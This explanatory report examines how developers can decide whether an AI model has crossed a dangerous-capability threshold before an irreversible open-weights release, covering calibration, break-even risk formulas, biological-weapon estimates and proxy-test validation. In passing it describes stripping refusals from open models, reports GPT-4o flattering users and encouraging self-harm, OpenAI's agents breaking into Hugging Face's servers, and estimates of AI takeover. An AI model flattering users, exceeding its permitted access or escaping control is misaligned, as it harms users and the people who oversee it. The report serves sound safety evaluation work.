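# Deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold before an irreversible release

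## What an irreversible release requires of a measurement

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, which makes the model a hosted model, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify them, which makes it an open-weights model. The term "open weights" is narrower than "open source", since many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

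Some abilities of AI models could help people do great harm, especially in biology and cyberattacks. Developers therefore test for these abilities before a release, and many have stated in advance a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards or hold the model back. The test result is one of several protections for a hosted model, but it is nearly the only one for an open-weight model, because nobody can take the model back once it is published.

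### Why publication is final

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy and share them indefinitely. The developer can close its own download page, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats this only as a way to slow the spread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the comparison.

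Safeguards do not survive publication either. A host can surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but someone who runs the model at home can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Some researchers have designed training methods to resist this tampering, but according to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples can undo them within minutes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model whose refusals have been removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from a company that publishes its own models, concedes that refusal cannot count as a durable safeguard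 in an open release.

The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. But filtering does not always work, and Casper and colleagues cite a failed attempt on gpt-oss. When it does work, it lowers the model's ability, so its effect should be counted in the measurement and not as a separate defence.

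The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A host can watch for misuse, ban accounts and tighten its safeguards in response. With open weights, no one can do this centrally, and licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

Hosting a model also carries risks. Users find ways to get around refusals, thieves may steal the weights, and the developer can't take back instructions the model has already given out. A wrong decision about a hosted model is therefore only partly repairable. The irreversibility of publishing weights doesn't mean that nobody should publish them. Open models let outsiders study and adapt the technology, and in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit them.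 But the developer has to discover any reason to withhold a model before releasing its weights.

### The release gate

A release gate is the point at which a developer decides, by stated criteria, whether to release a model. The simplest gate has four parts: a threshold, a measurement, a rule and an action. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The measurement might be a score out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The rule might be that a score under 50 clears the model, and the action is to publish or withhold the weights.

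Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult mostly because the threshold refers to something in the world, while the score only describes performance on a test. Musheno observes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill is a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model could do very well at troubleshooting and still leave a would-be attacker stuck at some other step.

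Company safety frameworks often write such gates as conditionals. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until mitigations Y are in place. This lets people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive agree on what to do if they do. In the essay's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

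The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of large developers, describes two thresholds that usually work in sequence. Crossing a capability threshold triggers closer scrutiny, and the developer then judges whether its safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to deploy. A hosted model that crosses the capability threshold can still pass this second stage. Safeguards do little to reduce the risk from an open-weight model because users can remove most of them. An error in the capability measurement therefore directly affects the outcome of an open-weight release.

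Frameworks that set capability thresholds for AI models are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine set capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

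At least one prominent developer has loosened its commitments. Anthropic (2026), whose policy of September 2023 was built on the if-then principle, reported in February that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. When models approached these thresholds, the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and adds a roadmap of public goals that are not hard commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours candour about constraints over promises that a company would not keep, but raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse. OpenAI (2026), however, said in May that its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, remained the foundation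 of its approach. Measurement matters just as much under looser commitments, because a developer that replaces a fixed rule with judgement still needs to know what its model can do.

### Three meanings of calibration

A gate's measurement includes the tests, evaluators' efforts to draw out the model's ability (elicitation), and the rule for interpreting the results. Changing any of these can change the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment essay explains that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with other prompts, further training or better tools, while a model that seems to have the ability may be repeating memorised answers to similar tasks. An error rate therefore applies to the whole procedure, not just the tests. Yet METR found commitments on full elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies.

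"Calibrated sensor" can mean three different things. In the engineering sense, calibrating a thermometer means recording what it shows in baths of known temperature, then using that record to convert later readings into temperatures. JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration by the same two steps and includes a statement of uncertainty. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low is still usable if its user knows this. Calibrating a test for a dangerous capability in this way would require a set of models whose real ability somebody had established independently, and such models are scarce.

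Forecasters call probabilities well calibrated when they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days for which a weather forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain. For a release gate, calibration would mean that if evaluators gave each of a group of models a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold, about one in twenty of those models was above it.

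People also call an alarm well calibrated when it goes off at the right level, which depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) separates this question from accuracy. In its illustration, radiologists who act on a mammogram when the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the cut-off at 2 percent, they catch 95 cancers and wrongly alarm 50 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off changes the balance between the two errors, but not the quality of the images or the skill of the radiologists. Choosing that balance requires judging how much harm each error does and how common the disease is.

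An invented example shows how a measurement can have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose evaluators already know that 20 of 100 models are above the threshold, and they run one test on all 100. Eighteen of the 20 models above the threshold score 50 or more, as do 8 of the 80 below it. The evaluators now know how scores relate to real ability, so the test is calibrated, though imperfect. Of the 26 models that score 50 or more, 18 are above the threshold, or about 69 percent.

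If a panel of experts looked at the scores and gave every high scorer a 95 percent chance of being dangerous, its forecasts would be badly calibrated even though the test was as good as before. Another panel might ignore the test and give every model a 20 percent chance. Its forecasts would match the observed frequency exactly but would be useless for deciding which model to publish. The example also gives no reason to set the cut-off at 50. Lowering it to 40 might catch 19 of the 20 dangerous models while stopping 24 of the 80 others, and testing cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

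Before an irreversible release, evaluators first need to know how a model's test score relates to its ability, including how often the score is wrong. Without this, they have no sound basis for estimating the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and a developer who moves the cut-off cannot tell how much that changes the chance of releasing a model that has crossed it or holding back one that has not.

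### The four outcomes of a gate

A yes-or-no gate has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong. The counts below come from the invented example, with the cut-off at 50.

| Real ability | Result of the procedure | Outcome | Models | Can the developer reverse the action later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | At or above | Correct hold | 18 | Yes, but it has no reason to |
| Above threshold | Below | False clearance | 2 | No, copies remain in circulation |
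| Below threshold | At or above | False alarm | 8 | Yes, it can publish later |
| Below threshold | Below | Correct release | 72 | No, but it has no reason to |

A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. Waiting can therefore have what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. This value depends on learning something during the delay, so a developer that holds a model and does no further work on it gains little.

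The table also contains two rates of false clearance, which are easy to confuse. The procedure misses 2 of the 20 dangerous models, or 10 percent. Among the 74 models that it clears, 2 are dangerous, or about 3 percent. A developer about to publish a cleared model will care about the second rate, but that rate depends on what share of the tested models are dangerous. If half of the 100 models were above the threshold and the test missed the same 10 percent of them, it would clear 5 dangerous models and 45 others, so 10 percent of the cleared models would be dangerous. As models in general become more capable, a larger share of those that an unchanged test clears will be dangerous.

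### Why experience comes too late

Many organisations get by with gates that may be poorly calibrated, because they learn from their mistakes. Whether they can learn depends on the feedback they get. Psychologists call a learning setting kind when feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked when it is missing or biased (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, 2015). Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes two of Hogarth's examples: a meteorologist, who soon learns whether a forecast was right, and an emergency room doctor, who sees how patients respond in the first hours but rarely finds out what became of them.

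A developer that hosts its model is somewhere between the two. It can observe how the model is used, and if it notices a mistake, it can restrict or withdraw the model and adjust the release criteria before the next decision. Each error has consequences, but it also helps the developer improve the measurement.

After an open-weight release, feedback on the decision is poor and comes too late to change it. A dangerous model cleared by mistake looks the same as a safe one until somebody misuses it and somebody else traces the harm back to it. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may discover that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release and misuse, and that the absence of catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The harms may also give little warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists sudden or irreversible impact among the features that distinguish the risks its members'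 frameworks address. Developers also learn little about whether they have withheld a safe model by mistake, because a model that stays private does no harm whether or not it was dangerous.

There are also too few cases to learn from. Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on the historical failure rates of components, but the Frontier Model Forum describes AI risk estimates as largely qualitative, with numbers often coming from expert consultation. Even a record of releases without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety. If each release carried a 26 percent chance of disaster, ten in a row would still pass without one about one time in twenty, and the next model would be more capable than those ten anyway. Slow studies can also be out of date by the time they finish. Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available when a long laboratory trial was complete.

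A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to learn the error rates of its capability test before deciding whether to release them. The evidence has to come from cases where a mistake is still tolerable, such as models whose ability is already known, experiments with volunteers on harmless stand-in tasks, or a period of hosted access.

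## Set the tolerable chance of a wrong release

Testing can reduce the chance of a wrong release but cannot eliminate it, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to decide how large a chance it will accept. That depends on how much a good release is worth and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a model is above the capability threshold, given everything the developer knows about it. (Estimating p from test results is a problem of its own, which a later section covers.) Publishing a model that is below the threshold brings a benefit b, publishing one that is above it causes a loss L, and holding the model counts as 0. On average, publishing is then worth (1 − p)b − pL. This is more than 0 only if

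p < b/(b + L).

For illustration, suppose the benefit of a safe release, b, is 1 and the loss from a wrong one, L, is 99. The developer should then publish only if p, the chance that the release is wrong, is below 1 percent. At 1 percent, 99 of every 100 releases would bring a benefit of 1 each, and the other would cause a loss of 99, cancelling the total benefit.

L is an average that weights each possible harm by its likelihood, since many models above the threshold might never contribute to a disaster. A 1 percent chance that a model is above the threshold therefore implies a chance of catastrophe well below 1 percent.

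The ability to recall a release reduces L. If a host could notice misuse and withdraw a model in time to avert 90 percent of the loss, L would fall from 99 to 9.9, and the tolerable chance would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. A developer could then reasonably host a model with a 5 percent chance of being above the threshold but refuse to publish its weights.

### What waiting is worth

A developer can usually also wait and learn more. Suppose that waiting costs a fraction d of the benefit and then reveals for certain whether the model is above the threshold. The developer will publish a safe model late, for a benefit of (1 − d)b, and hold a dangerous one. Compared with publishing at once, waiting avoids an average loss of pL and gives up an average benefit of (1 − p)db. Waiting is therefore better when

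p/(1 − p) > d × b/L.

If delay reduces the benefit by 5 percent, and b and L are as before, waiting is better whenever p is above about 0.05 percent, a limit about twenty times stricter than 1 percent. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of being above the threshold passes the 1 percent limit because publishing it has a positive average value of 0.50, but waiting is worth 0.95.

In practice, a further study will catch only a share s of the models above the threshold and will wrongly stop a share f of those below it. Waiting for the study is then better than publishing immediately when p/(1 − p) exceeds (d + f − df)/s times b/L. Because the study may clear a dangerous model, above some value of p the developer should hold the model whatever the study finds. The table gives the results for the same invented values of b, L and d.

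| What the delay teaches | Publish at once if p is | Wait and then decide if p is | Hold regardless if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | below 0.05% | above 0.05% | – |
| Catches 90% of dangerous models, wrongly stops 10% of safe ones | below 0.16% | 0.16% to 8% | above 8% |
| Catches 50% of dangerous models, stops no safe ones | below 0.10% | 0.10% to 1.9% | above 1.9% |
| Nothing | below 1% | – | above 1% |

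Waiting is therefore less worthwhile when the study is worse at catching dangerous models. If it caught only 5 percent of them, the losses from the delay would equal the gains, and the 1 percent rule would apply again.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Economists first worked out the value of waiting in decisions about land. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates a version in which a planner can preserve or develop a piece of land now and can choose again later, but cannot undo development. The planner does not yet know how much each use will be worth later, but will know by the second choice. Analysts commonly replaced the uncertain future benefits with their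 averages and picked the plan with the highest total. Fisher shows that this shortcut never overvalues preservation, and undervalues it whenever the new information could change the second choice.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which preserving a forest throughout turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, while preserving it at first and developing it later is worth 140. A planner who waits to find out will get 320 or 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing to permanent preservation. Henry, whose case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, proved that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

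Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes this from cases in which only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. In such cases, the need to learn favours some development. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms to illustrate how the case for waiting can disappear if only an irreversible commitment yields information.

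AI developers can learn a lot about a model without publishing its weights, by testing it further, retraining it as an attacker would, or hosting it for a while. But they can't fully predict what thousands of strangers will build with the weights, and waiting does little to reduce that uncertainty.

The original proofs also covered only all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. Economists later disagreed about how far the result extends beyond these cases. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) conclude that it holds widely and that the exceptions are unusual. The dispute matters little for publishing a particular set of weights, because that choice is close to all-or-nothing and the original proofs cover such choices. But irreversibility alone does not settle the decision, since Fisher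 and Hanemann point out that immediate development can still be right if its benefits are large enough.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The rule above limits the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Regulators of other dangerous technologies often limit the risk of harm instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, not by what a model can do. For instance, a rule might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

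In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about and allow comparisons between different dangers. But they require risk estimates, which are still unreliable for AI, partly because the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which know about potential attackers. A company that has to stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds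 when making decisions.

A developer can combine the two kinds of threshold in a short calculation. Suppose society would accept an added risk of 1 in a million per year of a mass-casualty attack, and a model above the capability threshold would add 1 in 1,000 per year. The developer could then publish if p was at most 0.1 percent. If such a model would add only 1 in 10,000, the limit on p would be 1 percent.

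Copying the acceptable risk from another industry would still require judgement. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some maritime regulators have used airline revenues to work out how much benefit should outweigh a death, but company revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific advances.

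### An estimate for biological weapons

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the harms and benefits of publishing models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thought publishing them would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if only hosted models had this ability and good safeguards kept them from helping with such weapons.

Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt took to have killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1 percent would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher total depends on how far the chance exceeds 0.1 percent and on the possibility of worse pandemics. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain, largely because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an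 attack.

Greenblatt valued each life at 1 million to 10 million dollars to account for wider economic damage, and this puts the loss at 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To match that loss, the ordinary benefits of openness would have to make economic output around 0.1 to 1 percent higher than it would be if the same models were hosted, which Greenblatt doubted.

The break-even probability depends heavily on L, and the two values of L differ only because they use different values for a life. If openness were worth 5 billion dollars a year (an invented figure), the tolerable chance would be 4.8 percent with the lower loss and 0.5 percent with the higher one.

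Greenblatt still concluded that the benefits of such releases probably outweigh the harms, because Greenblatt expected them to reduce the much larger danger that future AI systems will escape human control and take over. Open weights would do this by letting researchers outside the AI companies retrain models and study their internals, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected deaths from AI overall at perhaps 20 percent of humanity.

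This conclusion depends on an effect that nobody can measure. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing that figure by one part in 16,000, or 100,000 deaths, would offset a year of the estimated biological harm. An increase of the same size would double the harm. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also increase the danger by helping outsiders make AI more capable. Critics replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which developers could publish at less risk.

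Greenblatt did not advocate releasing such models, and thought a company that did so without an impartial third party's approval would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. Greenblatt also expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

### What holding costs

The calculation so far has valued holding a model at 0, but holding can also do harm. Koessler and colleagues note that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Withholding it could delay a treatment, and records of AI incidents would not include the patients who died waiting. If holding does harm c whether or not the model is dangerous, the limit on p becomes (b + c)/(b + L). With the earlier values and c at 10, the tolerable chance rises from 1 percent to 11 percent.

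*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter published in July, defends the release of open-weight models. It had 25 corporate signatories on the day it was published (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI, which joined late, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights let universities, public institutions and small firms build on advanced models they could not afford to train. They also argue that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

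They also argue that open release improves safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws, whereas a closed one may fail in ways they cannot detect. If society depends on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company can affect everyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists similar benefits, including spreading power beyond a few countries and laboratories.

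At least one incident supports the argument that open-weight models help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument mathematically. Withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. A state agency or rich criminal group may be able to steal one, or use a foreign one, sooner than a small security team can find a substitute. In the paper's illustrative settings, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent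 of defenders would still lack one. If both groups could make equal use of the model, publishing it would therefore add more to defence. Unskilled attackers, however, have few alternatives and would gain almost the full benefit of a release.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With a wider range, controlled access came out best in 32.3 percent of cases, almost level with safeguarded publication. The baseline settings also assume that default safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, which seems high when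 anyone can download versions with the refusals already removed.

The benefits lost by delaying a release may also be permanent. A model can lose most of its value within months if better ones appear, and by then users may have built their products on a competitor's. If a delay eliminated 80 percent of the benefit, waiting for a study would be justified only when p was above 0.8 percent, even if the study revealed the truth. That is close to the simple rule. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where acting early may waste unrecoverable money and acting late may allow irreversible warming.

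These are strong reasons not to treat delay as harmless, but weaker reasons to publish a particular model, because a developer can often host it instead. Hosting can provide much of the medical, scientific and defensive benefit, so b and c should include only what publication adds, such as privacy, independence from the provider, and the freedom to modify the model.

The safety argument is also disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

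### How well anyone can estimate the loss

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

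Their example was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They calculated that public access to a hosted model this capable would add about $68 billion of harm a year. The result is proportional to the starting estimate, so it ranges from $14 billion to $136 billion across the interval.

Even this range leaves out most of the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, including how much each form of release changes the harm, and present these choices as illustrations. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help offset three-quarters of the harm from common, low-skill attacks, the central figure would fall to about 31 billion dollars. The only dollar result they claim strongly is that the added harm exceeds 1 billion dollars a year across the whole range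 of starting estimates. They gave no figure for biology because they found the evidence too thin.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes estimating how a system affects risk after deployment as complex and dependent on context. Better calculations of the value of waiting would not remove this difficulty. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

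The formula is therefore a poor way to derive an exact limit, but a developer can start from the p its tests can establish and work out how large b must be relative to L to justify publishing. Suppose the tests can show only that p is no more than 5 percent. At 5 percent, publishing is better than holding only if L is less than 19 times b. With Greenblatt's figures for biology, openness would have to be worth more than about 5 billion dollars a year at the low end and 53 billion at the high end. A board or regulator can ask the developer to defend the claim that openness is worth that much, even if nobody knows L exactly. People whose estimates of L range from 50 to 5,000 times b can still all conclude that a 5 percent chance is too high.

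The choice of b and L also depends on whose gains and losses count. A company receives the revenue and reputation from a release but bears only part of any harm. With the original values, the limit for society was a 1 percent chance of a wrong release, but a company that expected to receive the whole benefit and bear a tenth of the loss would accept a 9 percent chance. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also warn that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight. The developer should therefore commit to a limit, and to the assumptions behind it, before seeing the test results.

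## Choose tests and check them against real-world performance

A developer can apply a limit on the chance of a wrong release only if its tests show how likely a model is to be above the threshold. Most large developers' frameworks include a similar threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. The most direct test would be to have novices try to make a weapon with the model's help, which no evaluator can allow. Evaluators therefore run safer tests and infer from the results whether the model could give that help. Turning the threshold into a test score takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model.

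### What the threshold leaves undefined

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" biological threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and counts assistance only if it goes beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI may soon change this wording. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was under way.

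Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical level at the point where a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift, or added ability, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Amazon's framework describes a model whose expert-level, interactive instruction gives "material uplift" and would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

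| Framework | Whom the model helps | Baseline for comparison | Terms with no amount attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "uplift", "additional expected harm" |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research and tools | "material", "reliably" |

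According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), all its members' thresholds depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and developers have to judge how much uplift qualifies. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed at a task without a model and 8 percent succeed with one. Consistent with their frameworks, one developer could call this a 60 percent increase and withhold the model, while another could call it a three-percentage-point increase and release it.

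The baseline also affects the result. Suppose four successive models raise the success rate from 5 percent to 8, 11, 14 and 17 percent. A developer that compares each model with the tools already available might clear all four, because each adds only three points, even though together they more than triple the rate. Using a fixed baseline year avoids this, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may become too inflexible as other resources improve.

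*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, sets a numerical threshold for "material uplift". Experts score attack plans people write with and without a model. Uplift is material if, on any one of the scores, the average rises by at least 10 percent of the scale and the difference is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for people who plan with the model from the start and for people who use it to improve a plan they already wrote.

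Outsiders can check whether a developer followed this definition, but the outcome depends on the size of the study. Small studies rarely produce significant differences, so a developer is more likely to clear its model if it recruits fewer people. The 10 percent figure is also a matter of judgement, since a plan's score does not show how much danger one more point adds.

### From the wording to a score

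To turn a threshold's wording into a test, evaluators start with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, with what resources and by what steps. In the biology scenario that Gupta and colleagues used, a lone attacker with $7,500 wants to cause at least 100 casualties. To play this attacker, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a biology degree. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold concerned an attacker who had funding and up to a year. A model might help one of these attackers much more than the other.

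Evaluators then ask experts where such an attacker would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum lists likely bottlenecks, including obtaining materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and releasing the agent. A developer that tests only troubleshooting assumes that this step would stop an attacker even if the model helped with the others.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures this kind of troubleshooting. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and most require the test-taker to pick out every correct statement from a list. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialties, with internet access, scored 22.1 percent on average. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

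The last step is to choose a cut-off. The expert average is an obvious candidate, but it is more useful for clearing a model than for showing that it has crossed the threshold. If a novice with a model still does much worse than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains, but matching the expert's score doesn't show that it is gone. Virologists who average 22.1 percent on the test can do laboratory work that novices cannot, so much of their skill must lie outside what the test measures. A model that outscores them may lack that skill or be unable to pass it on.

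### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already accepted. If the new model scores consistently lower on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, the developer can infer that it is no more dangerous. These tests are mostly automated and take days. A developer can also argue that a new model is about as capable as one it already hosts behind safeguards, so the same safeguards will work again. For an open-weight release, however, the older model has to be acceptable without safeguards.

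Relative assessments are least reliable near the threshold, where a small rise in score might reflect an important gain in ability. A developer whose model is near it needs a bottleneck assessment, which tests directly for the skills that experts think attackers lack. It can establish that an important obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model. Testing takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The conclusion will be wrong if the experts picked the wrong obstacle, or if attackers combine two models that each make up for the other's weaknesses. Better tools may also let a model pass a test next year that it fails today. A developer who hosts a model can retest it and respond, but one who plans to publish it has to allow for those tools in advance.

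In a threat simulation, people carry out a large part of an attack in harmless form, some with the model and some without it. (For cyberattacks, the model may do the whole task itself.) The simulation includes many steps, so the developer does not have to know which one is the bottleneck. But a simulation can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Participants also usually get a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum considers simulations the most direct measure widely available, but so expensive that developers may do best to run them periodically and apply the results to similar models.

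### How to validate a proxy test

A test like the Virology Capabilities Test is a safe, cheap proxy for an ability that evaluators cannot test directly. To validate it, evaluators have to show that its scores predict a more direct measure, such as novices' success in a threat simulation.

Suppose three older models score 20, 40 and 60 on a proxy test. In a laboratory trial, 5 percent of novices succeed without a model, and 5, 6 and 15 percent succeed with the three models. Success rises with the test score, and most of the increase comes somewhere between 40 and 60. If the developer decided beforehand that a success rate of 10 percent was too high, it should clear models only up to a score of about 40 until someone has run the trial with a model that scores in between. If the three rates had been 5, 15 and 6 percent, the score would not have predicted success, and the developer would have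 no basis for a cut-off.

OpenAI's framework includes some validation of its automated tests. OpenAI runs these tests on every covered model and sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest the model may have crossed a capability threshold. "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (simulated misuse) or laboratory studies, then provide evidence on whether the automated results are right. But if a model stays under the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude without a deep dive that it has not crossed the capability threshold. Models that a faulty test wrongly clears may therefore never get a deep dive. To find such errors, a developer would have to run deep dives on some low-scoring models too.

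The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often do too little to establish whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Cost is probably one reason. The trial in the invented example would need four groups of novices and a working laboratory, while the largest published trial of this kind had only two groups.

### What trials with novices have found

The earliest trials measured planning. Gupta and colleagues describe one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without the AI models available in summer 2023. Plans made with the models did not differ significantly in viability from those made without them.

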